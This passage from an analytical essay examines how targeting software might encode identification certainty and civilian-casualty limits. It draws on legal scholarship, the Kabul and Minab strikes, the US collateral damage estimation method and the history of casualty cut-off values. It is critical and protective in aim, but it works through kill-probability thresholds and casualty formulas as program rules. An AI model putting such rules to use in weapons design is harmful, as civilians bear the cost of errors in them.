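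That calculation assumes that fighters and civilians look the same in both places, but they may not. Trumbull notes that a weapon trained on synthetic data may perform differently in the field, and that one that keeps learning after activation may change its behaviour. A reviewer therefore needs test results from the place of use, or somewhere very like it, and from the version of the software that the force will run.

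It is hard to measure how often identifications are correct, because nobody should test them by firing at people. Testers can use cases where the truth comes out another way, such as when a flagged vehicle later stops at a checkpoint. But these cases are not a random sample. Checkpoint stops, for example, leave out drivers who avoid checkpoints, who are probably the ones a commander most wants to know about.

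A force's own strike records may not show how often it misidentifies people. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one strike in five killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. That figure includes strikes that killed civilians near a real Islamic State target, but the journalists attributed many other deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with fighters. Anyone who calibrated a program on the coalition's figures would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of its identifications.

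Evidence for an identification also becomes less reliable with age. On 28 February 2026 an American missile struck an elementary school next to a military installation in Minab, Iran, killing more than 168 civilians, according to the Homeland Security Newswire's *The Dangers of Hegseth's "Warfighter" Ethos*. It cites New York Times reporting which suggests that outdated intelligence had misidentified the school as a target. If so, the targeting file may once have been right about the building. A program that stores an identification also needs to store its date, and lower p as the identification gets older.

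### What the law and policy say about doubt

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", and Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Read literally, these rules would forbid attacking a target that is 99% certain to be lawful, but states do not fight that way. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace how the drafters left the required level of doubt unsettled. The drafters rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until someone established otherwise, and a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act.

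Later attempts are not much more exact. Under Britain's manual, the benefit of the doubt applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. A group of experts on air and missile warfare set the threshold at the level of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire. That standard may help a judge, but a programmer must decide what a reasonable attacker would do before coding it. There seems to be agreement that speculation is never enough.

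Until 2023, the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual rejected the presumption of civilian status, warning that it could increase the danger to civilians and weaken respect for the law. The legal scholar Adil Haque called the Manual's position on doubt unreasonable and dangerous in *Misdirected* (2017). Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives (quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*).

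How much this changed is debatable. An article in Lawfare suggests that the earlier text had already nearly stated the presumption. The new wording also sets no level of certainty, since information can "indicate" something strongly or weakly.

Two other American phrases come from policy. In Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces had to make a "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. A 2013 White House policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. The government attached no percentages to either phrase. They sound similar, but if a designer coded "reasonable certainty" as 90% and "near certainty" as 99%, the formula would treat the harm of a wrongful killing as 9 times the gain in the first case and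 99 times in the second.

Schmitt and Schauss do not think that positive identification shows what the law requires, and a government can relax a policy whenever it likes. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among military lawyers preparing for large-scale war who accept the law but want fewer policy limits on top of it. Losing the staff who make identification estimates trustworthy can also weaken a safeguard, even if the written threshold stays at 90%. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, US Central Command warned in 2025 that cutting its civilian-protection staff would increase the risk of target misidentification, but the Defense Secretary cut the programme anyway.

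### Whether important targets need less certainty

Schmitt and Schauss argue that no fixed level of certainty fits the law. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more doubt an attacker may accept. They write the condition as

VDE · PDE > VUH · PUH

where VDE is the value of the desired effect, PDE the probability of achieving it, VUH the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be protected, and PUH the probability of that harm. They then break the probabilities down. PDE is the chance that the identification is right, times the chance that the strike kills or damages the target, times the strength of the link between that result and the effect the attacker wants. PUH is the chance that the identification is wrong, times the chance that the strike does its damage.

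For a person, the chance that the strike kills is the same on both sides and cancels out, leaving the rule p·B > (1 − p)·C, where B is the value of the effect times the strength of the link between the death and that effect. A weak link can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose disrupting an insurgent group is worth 5 and wrongly killing someone costs 5. If killing the commander would certainly disrupt the group, the threshold is 50%. If a deputy would probably take over by evening and the link is only 0.2, B falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 83%.

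The two lawyers insist that nobody should apply the formula mechanically, and they offer no numbers for it. A targeting program would have to put numbers into the formula and apply it mechanically.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, had already criticized this kind of balancing. Under the formula, a large enough B justifies deliberately killing someone who is probably, or almost certainly, a civilian. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. Haque thinks that no gain can justify this, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from doing so. He therefore requires soldiers, at a minimum, to reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. In a later book, he explains that the evidence for this belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be solid enough to support a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty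 depends on the stakes. Soldiers may act on reasonable belief when they attack armed men who seem about to kill a much larger number of people, but they nearly always need conclusive reasons to kill someone who poses no immediate threat.

Haque also expects soldiers to take whatever risk they need to reach the required certainty, or hold their fire. This demand is much easier to meet with an unmanned aircraft, because flying lower for a better view risks the aircraft but doesn't endanger a pilot.

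In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a different argument, that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the person was innocent. On this view, C grows as p falls. The table below compares the plain rule with a version that has a minimum and a version in which C grows. The figures are illustrative, and neither Haque nor Lazar proposed them. C is 9 in the first two versions and 90 × (1 − p) in the third, so all three agree when B is 1.

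| Gain B | Plain rule | Plain rule, but never below "more likely than not" | C grows with the chance of innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 50% | over 50% | 73% |
| 81 | 10% | over 50% | 40% |

A growing C slows the slide but does not stop it. One objection to Lazar is that the victim loses a life either way, so the attacker's recklessness should affect how much we blame the attacker, not how much the death counts. That seems a fair point about victims, but there is some reason for a rule for attackers to be written so that it discourages recklessness in advance.

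Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings ideas from outside the law into it, while their own balancing matches what states and the ICRC say. They have good support for the claim that the required certainty depends on context, but less for the claim that it falls as the target's value rises. The ICRC's guidance lists the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people, but not the target's general value. Britain's reference to preserving the military situation comes closer to supporting their claim about the target's value.

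They also argue by analogy with proportionality, where a large advantage can justify more civilian harm. But that test concerns people near a lawful target, and here the doubt is about the person the attacker is aiming at. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* nonetheless uses similar reasoning to argue that a commander may lawfully use an anti-tank weapon that could mistake construction vehicles for tanks, if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage.

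*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) offers a friendlier criticism of *Killing in the Fog of War*. It keeps a minimum standard but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, because it argues that relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. It adds that the minimum already reflects the difference between killing and letting die, so that difference should not be counted again above the minimum, and that it matters little when soldiers owe special duties to one another. The change makes the standard easier to apply to software, because a program can compare evidence but probably has no beliefs.

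"More likely than not" is still a low bar. By the formula, a 51% threshold implies that the harm of killing a farmer is only slightly greater than the benefit of killing a fighter. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, would apply this standard to civilians suspected of taking part in the fighting. According to Schmitt and Schauss, his scheme borrows its levels of certainty from American search-and-seizure law, and requires less evidence against ordinary military targets and more against unconventional targets far from the fighting.

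Even people who accept balancing have a strong reason to set a minimum level of certainty for a program. B is estimated by people who want the attack to succeed, and they can easily exaggerate it. Without a minimum, any exaggeration of B reduces the evidence the program requires before it kills someone.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. The US military expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. On 29 August, analysts followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. They saw its driver stop near a building they linked to Islamic State, give other men lifts, and load containers they took for explosives. A drone then fired a missile at the car in a courtyard and killed ten civilians,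 seven of them children.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The men were his colleagues, and the New York Times found that the containers probably held water. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, admitted the mistake on 17 September and said the military had acted on reasonable certainty.

A hypothetical example shows how a day of errands can make a driver look like a bomber. Suppose the chance that he is a bomber is 1 in 1,000 before anyone watches his car. Analysts then see him do five things, each twice as likely if he is a bomber as if he is an ordinary worker. Five doublings multiply the odds by 32, which raises the probability to about 3%. If the analysts already suspect him and treat each action as five times as likely for a bomber, the odds grow 3,125-fold and the probability reaches 76%. Even 3% is too high if the observations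 are connected. A man with an office job visits the office, drives colleagues and carries things for them, so the five observations are closer to one piece of evidence than to five separate ones.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) treats such biases as part of the legal problem of deciding that something is a military objective. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than real soldiers.

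The Kabul strike supports Heller's description of people more strongly than it supports his forecast, because a program that added points for each suspicious act would have made the same mistake, probably in less time.

The sliding standard would not have helped either. If stopping a bomb that would kill 100 people counts as 100 and wrongly killing the driver counts as 1, the threshold is just under 1%, so even the more cautious estimate of 3% would have allowed the strike. A "more likely than not" minimum would have blocked the strike at 3%, but not at 76%. Such a minimum works only if the estimate is sound, and in Kabul the estimate was the problem. Said recommended that future strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the identification. They would provide a useful second look if they did not start from the same suspicion.

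## Estimating civilian harm before a strike

Once staff have identified a target, they have to predict who else the attack would hurt. American forces do this with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The fullest official account released to the public is probably the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015).

An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), replaced a manual from 2007. At least two editions have followed the 2015 one. US Central Command used edition C, which is classified, for strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites edition E, dated 31 July 2024, whose text does not appear to be public. The course still covers the no-strike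 process, five levels of analysis and a casualty worksheet, so the 2015 edition's outline has probably survived, though its details may have changed.

### Five questions and five levels

Before an attack, somebody has to answer five questions:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or hazards such as toxic chemicals within reach of the weapon's effects?
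3. Would a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The analyst who estimates civilian harm confirms that someone has identified the target, and stops if no one has. The analyst isn't responsible for the identification itself.

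The analyst then works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst marks an area around the target, with a radius that allows for the weapon's effects and aiming errors. If nothing protected is inside the area, the result is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analyst moves up a level and repeats the check with tighter restrictions on the attack.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a "low" result allows |
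|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | An attack without tactical restrictions |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | An attack with that class of weapon |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse setting | An attack with that combination |
| 4 | Usually, a burst underground or inside the target, with nearby civilians indoors | An attack under those tighter restrictions |
| 5 | The restrictions may not be enough, so the analyst estimates casualties | An attack if the estimate is within the limit in the force's orders, perhaps only by day or by night |

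Some targets go to level 5 whatever the earlier levels show. They include "dual-use" targets, such as a power station that serves both an army and a city, and targets where the enemy has placed civilians as involuntary human shields. Only level 5 can result in a "high" rating, and a strike rated "high" needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated that authority.

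People can still be hurt when the result is "low". At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 40 people stood just outside it, the result would still be "low", even though nearly four of them might be seriously wounded on average.

To shrink the danger area, planners can delay the fuse so that the weapon bursts underground or inside the target, set it to burst in the air, change the direction of attack, move the aiming point, or take account of walls that would shield people. An air burst does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outdoors. Moving the aiming point may spare a clinic but cause the weapon to miss the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore describe the method as balancing risks to civilians, the mission and the force's own troops.

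For a moving target like the grey pickup, the estimate depends on where it will be when the missile arrives. An analyst can draw the danger radius around each building along the route, and a strike gets a "low" result only if the analyst is reasonably confident that the pickup will be outside all of them. A strike on the open road would probably get that result, but one on the shopping street would not. With three minutes to decide, though, the drone crew would probably make a "field" estimate, which is typically a spoken judgement. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that carries more risk.

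### No-strike lists

Answering the second question requires knowing what each building is. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places that its forces may not attack. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. A less sensitive category includes homes, markets, power plants and food stores. Aid organisations and allies can report locations, and a command can add an at-risk site before anyone has verified it.

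Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack. In general, only the regional commander or a deputy chosen for the purpose can remove a site from the list. Their approval is not required when troops are under fire from the site, or when the strike is urgent and intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site.

The first draft of a list comes from a database search for category codes such as "hospital" or "school". The search misses any school filed under a military code. The 2015 rules tried to deal with part of this problem by requiring that a school inside a military base have its own boundary and entry, and that staff assume it was a school unless they confirmed otherwise.

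Commands were also supposed to base their estimates on images no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a senior commander agreed and nothing suggested that the area had changed. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff added in a footnote that no one had to update the underlying database, so a force could have a recent photograph of a building and a ten-year-old description of it.

### The casualty formula

At level 5 the analyst multiplies three numbers:

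casualties = (area affected ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 units of area × casualty factor

Suppose a strike would affect 600 square metres of an apartment building that holds 20 people per 1,000 square metres, and would harm half of those present. The estimate is 0.6 × 20 × 0.5, or 6 people. If the building is three times as full as the analyst assumed, because relatives have fled there from the next town, the estimate should be 18 for the same weapon and target.

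That invented case has the same form as the released method, except that the Americans measure area in square feet and allow only two casualty factors, 1 and 0.25. The unit of area makes no difference if the density uses the same unit, but an analyst could not choose a factor of 0.5. The estimate for the same building would be 12 or 3, or 36 or 9 if it held three times as many people.

The factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that the inner half of the danger radius touches, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half touches. Moving the aiming point by a metre could therefore cut a building's estimate to roughly a quarter, even though the real danger to the people inside would hardly change.

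The population density comes from a table for the country or region, with separate figures for day, night and special events. A school is nearly empty at night, so a strike that exceeds the limit by day may fall within it at night, in which case the analyst adds the restriction "night attack only". If observers know how many people are in the building, their count replaces the table's figure for as long as they keep watching. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the buildings and rounds the total up to a whole number.

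This number combines deaths and injuries. A reviewer who compares it with deaths alone will make the estimate look too high, or hide that it was too low.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against treating the result as a precise casualty count. They list several things the method does not cover, and the worksheet's design leaves out others.

- **People nobody could predict.** The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians unless someone has precise information about them. A family that arrives ten minutes after the count is not in the estimate either.
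- **Secondary explosions**, such as those from stored ammunition or fuel.
- **Weapons that go wrong.** The method assumes that the weapon and its guidance work as designed.
- **Flying debris from damaged buildings.** Forces have seen that it is a significant danger, but nobody had measured its effects when the Joint Chiefs issued the 2015 instruction.
- **Later harm from lost water or power.** The worksheet has room for separate estimates of floods and toxic clouds, but no line for patients who die when a hospital's electricity fails. If a strike is likely to damage a civilian transmission line and nothing else, the result is level 5 "low".
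- **The wrong building function.** A warehouse that is now a shelter gets the density of a warehouse.

The 2015 instruction also does not require an estimate for many direct-fire weapons, including machine guns and tank cannon. An armed robot with a machine gun would therefore not need one, though the law on proportionality would still apply.

Other features push the estimate up. The radii are rounded up, and the density tables use standard maximum figures, so a building will often hold fewer people than the table assumes. The Joint Chiefs call the method conservative for reasons like these. Only a comparison of estimates with the results of actual strikes can show whether this caution makes up for the omissions.

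### Whether the estimates come true

A fair comparison would group strikes by their estimates. If 200 strikes each had an estimate of 2, investigators should later find about 400 casualties in total. If they find 900, the estimates in that group were too low. The comparison would also have to include strikes with an estimate of zero, where any casualty at all counts as an error. (Even a method that is right on average can look too low in such a test, because commanders are more likely to approve strikes whose estimates happen to err low.)

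In 2010 a study for the Joint Staff called for real-world data to validate the method. A 2018 follow-up study, co-written by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data", according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. The 2018 study noted that the process could overestimate civilian harm as well as underestimate it. Correcting overestimates would let commanders carry out strikes they were wrongly rejecting. Lewis told the newspaper that strikes on buildings were a systematic problem, causing civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval.

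According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that its process is rigorous, that it regularly updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, and that it doesn't need statistics on how well its estimating software performs in operations. Lewis replied that such statistics were practical and necessary, because he saw differences between predicted and actual harm. His argument seems stronger, because weapons tests can show how far fragments fly but not how many people are sheltering in a basement in Mosul.

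On 17 March 2017, American forces bombed a building in western Mosul from which two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi troops less than 65 metres away. The bomb killed the snipers and, according to the military's inquiry, set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. More than 100 civilians died. Files that Central Command later released under the Freedom of Information Act show that planners made no informal estimate of civilian harm just before the strike, because the strike was urgent and earlier analysis had indicated that civilians were unlikely to be there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the commander did not know about the civilians and would have refused the strike if he had.

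Even a full estimate would have left out the planted explosives. It might also have been far off on the number of people, since density tables describe ordinary use and this building was in the middle of a battle. John Emery, a scholar who has written on the ethics of such software, told Defense Daily that the deaths were nonetheless foreseeable and the strike negligent, given what the military knew about urban warfare. That judgement is harder to make about one building than about the whole campaign, in which commanders had months to learn that families were sheltering in houses.

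Investigators on the ground have generally found more civilian deaths than the military has. Khan and Gopal, whose figures for northern Iraq far exceeded the coalition's, visited sites it had bombed. In 2019 Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed more than 1,600 civilians in Raqqa, Syria, about ten times the number the coalition had admitted by then. They drew on site visits, interviews and online reports. In 2021 the New York Times published the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Its reporters visited some of the sites and described repeated failures to detect civilians.

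These investigations show that the military missed many deaths in its official counts after strikes. They are weaker evidence about the formula, because they don't show what analysts predicted for each strike. But a force that doesn't count deaths accurately has no reliable data with which to correct its estimates.

American operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, according to the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself). All of these casualties came from three air strikes in Yemen, including one on Ras Isa port that killed 80 civilians. For the strike near Saada, a table in the report gives 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text gives 47 dead and 68 injured, so at least one of them is wrong. The total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure and would fall to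 132 with the text's.

Staff counted a case if it was more likely than not that American weapons had hurt civilians. For the Yemen strikes, they used intelligence, imagery and public sources, but interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, because the area was contested. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. The Department of War publishes no pre-strike estimates alongside these figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 80 deaths at the port were more than planners expected.

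Official and outside counts of civilian casualties can differ because they rely on different evidence and definitions. The military has flight records, strike video and secret intelligence, while outside groups often have survivors' accounts, local records and names. Aerial video doesn't show who is under a collapsed roof, and witnesses may not know whose aircraft dropped the bomb. If a unit cannot match reported harm to one of its own strikes, it may recommend closing the case, so an incomplete strike log can lower the official count. The report also leaves out people who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. It lists no civilian casualties for the 2025 strikes on people the department calls "narco-terrorists" in Latin America and the Caribbean, which is correct only if those people were not civilians.

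Counts of civilian casualties can also change years after an attack. After interviews and site visits, officials in 2025 added eight dead and 14 injured from a raid in Iraq in January 2018. They also added a teenage boy killed by a strike in Somalia that April. A tester who compared estimates with outcomes a year after those attacks would have used counts that left out these casualties.

### The school in Minab

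Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab in February 2026, on the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Recent reports put the dead at more than 150, including about 120 children, though an earlier report gave more than 168. American officials first suggested that Iranian forces were responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

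The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by about 2017, and a football pitch and painted play areas in 2018. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

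Planners reportedly used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the account, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. The images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or nobody may have recognised what they showed. In any of these cases, using them would have broken the 90-day rule in the 2015 instruction, if the current edition still has that rule.

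American forces had other chances to catch the mistake, but they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checks. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Those teams were responsible for mapping civilian surroundings, and the Pentagon had cut their staff.

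The role of AI is less clear. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff prepare targets. It cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Officials said some personnel trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No evidence has emerged that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

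Most of this account of the targeting process comes from anonymous officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that an intelligence review tied to the strike had been delayed. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven put the school forward as a target or only displayed an entry that people had already chosen. They also cannot tell whether analysts working without the software would have found the 2019 note. Either the software or the order to hit so many targets at once could plausibly have made the process too fast for checking.

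A United Nations fact-finding mission did not settle those questions, but it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike on the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

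### How a wrong label produces zero

Nobody has published the casualty estimate for Minab, if there was one. But under the released method, a school full of children could get a casualty estimate of zero.

The worksheet has lines for civilian buildings near the target and for targets with both military and civilian uses. It has no line for people inside a purely military target, because the method assumes they are not civilians. If a strike would affect all of a school with 1,500 square metres of floor space and 120 people per 1,000 square metres, a casualty factor of 1 gives an estimate of 180 casualties.

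| Label in the database | What the analyst does | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| School, next to a military target | Counts it as a nearby civilian building | 180 |
| Building with military and civilian uses | Counts the people inside | 180 |
| Military facility | Leaves out the people inside | 0 |

A school labeled "school" would be on the no-strike list, and the process should stop before anyone estimates casualties. If the school is mislabeled "military facility" and no other civilian building is close by, the analysis can end at level 1 with "low", which the method treats as the safest result. A more accurate missile does not help, because it is more likely to hit the school.

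The estimate of zero is correct if the label is correct. If there is a 5% chance that the building is really the school, the expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 180, or 9, more than the 6 in the apartment building example. If 1% of the 1,000 targets in a campaign have the wrong label, forces will attack ten wrong buildings, each of which may have had an estimate of zero.

A designer could not reasonably ignore this kind of error. In another footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The formula therefore omits what they considered the main cause of the harm it is meant to predict. A program that compared the formula's output with a casualty limit would approve strikes on misidentified targets most readily.

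A rule set can reduce the problem by rechecking the label at the time of the estimate. It could block a "low" estimate when the images are older than a set limit, and search every connected database for notes that contradict the entry. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such tools can find a note like the one from 2019 only if they are connected to the system where the analyst wrote it.

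## Setting a limit on expected civilian deaths

To decide whether to fire at the pickup, a force may compare the estimate of two civilian deaths with a casualty threshold, a number it has fixed in advance. If the threshold is an absolute limit, every strike with a higher estimate is barred, but if it is an approval limit, those strikes go to a more senior commander, who may still allow them.

### An approval limit is not a pass mark

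The American threshold, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), limited which strikes a decision maker could approve. Adams (2017) defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties for each strike "within a decision maker's authority". A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News (*This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*) that it was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", not whether to attack.

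A strike below the limit still has to pass the proportionality test, which the local commander has to apply. People can forget this. According to an intelligence official who was present, someone asked a special operations drone team how they decided when there were too many civilians to risk a strike. "As long as it's under 10", a soldier answered, "we're good to take the shot." If he meant it literally, he was treating a limit on his commander's authority as permission to fire. But the story is second-hand, and his answer may have been shorthand that doesn't describe what his unit did.

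A designer makes the same mistake by coding the limit as "if expected deaths are 10 or fewer, attack". The targets below are invented.

| Target | Expected deaths | Approval limit of 10 | Absolute limit of 10 | Program that fires at 10 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar crew shelling a base | 2 | Local commander decides | Not barred, but somebody still has to decide | Fires |
| Lookout with a phone | 9 | Local commander decides, and should almost certainly refuse | Not barred, but somebody still has to decide | Fires |
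| Rocket launcher about to hit a crowded town | 12 | Senior commander decides | Barred | Holds fire |

Nine deaths are very probably excessive for one lookout, but the program fires because its rule doesn't include the target's value. The rule also treats two deaths and none as equally acceptable.

To keep the original meaning, the program should use the limit to determine which officer may decide on a strike. One officer may decide below the limit, and only a different, designated officer may decide above it. If the radio link fails and no officer can answer, the program should hold fire. When a weapon picks its target after launch, no officer can review the strike, so the number can only add an absolute limit to the judgement the commander made before launch.

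### The American cut-off value

In an interview with Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traced the NCV to a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten, who ran the Predator operations cell, was sure that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. A lawyer at US Central Command said nobody could prove it and stopped the strike.

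Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten explained that if the limit was six and there were four possible civilians, a commander could go ahead and the lawyers would have to stand down. This is one officer's recollection, and he clearly thought the lawyer was wrong. If it is accurate, the limit began partly as a way to get strikes approved.

The limit on expected civilian deaths was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and the term NCV came into use by 2011. The values were usually secret, so the public figures come from leaks, anonymous officials and retired officers. Defense Daily and BuzzFeed News published some of these figures, as did Military Times, which interviewed six defence officials, and the Los Angeles Times, in Nick McDonell's opinion piece *Civilian casualties are not inevitable*.

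| War and period | Reported value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily; BuzzFeed News, from documents released by WikiLeaks |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 | Los Angeles Times |
| Islamic State, at first | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
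| Islamic State, by 2016 | 5 in Iraq; up to 10 in some areas | BuzzFeed News; Military Times |

These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because one war could have many values at once. Gersten said that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30 when a low-level commander typically had zero. In the campaign against Islamic State, a higher value might cover a single city block for a few hours. (Officials and reporters also use "casualties" and "deaths" loosely, so a value of 10 may or may not include the injured.)

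Gersten, who later served as a deputy commander in that campaign, said that when he needed a limit of 14 or 15, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, at night. Each time, he said, Austin told him to do what he thought best. If the senior officer never refuses, referral does little except create a record. But Gersten may have asked only about strikes he could justify, and he said that discussions could take hours when there was time for them.

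In late 2015 the Pentagon let the campaign's commander approve more of the riskier strikes himself. A partly declassified review of 2015 to 2017 found that delegating approval was not a major cause of the rise in civilian casualties, according to The Cipher Brief. The review relied on casualties the military had confirmed, and outside investigators found many more, so it is fairly weak evidence that delegating approval made little difference.

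The Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found the values "either effective or useful", but gave no data. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who later advised the Dutch civilian-protection organisation PAX, also thought the NCV had served little purpose, because nobody checked the estimates against actual deaths. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, the population figures came from old censuses.

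In 2021, officials were drafting a new instruction on civilian harm, and it was unclear whether they would restore the NCV or adopt a test without numbers. The instruction, issued in December 2023, does not appear to include the NCV.

### What governs American strikes in 2026

As of 2026, no published American rule is known to set a general casualty limit. The rules of engagement for a particular operation may contain one, but governments usually keep those rules secret.

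The law of war, the collateral damage method and a policy on civilian harm still apply. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed that policy in May. The policy's main documents are Instruction 3000.17, from December 2023, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction from July 2024. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and studies past harm. Neither requirement includes a limit on deaths, as the Inspector General describes them.

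A 2022 action plan listed 133 steps for carrying out the policy by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon had made progress by February 2025, when senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the centre. The Army also wanted to scrap Instruction 3000.17. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. By April 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision, but the programme's steering committee had already stopped meeting, the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, and many of the staff had left or moved to other jobs.

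*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. ProPublica reported that Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 civilian-harm staff, but had one when the war with Iran began.

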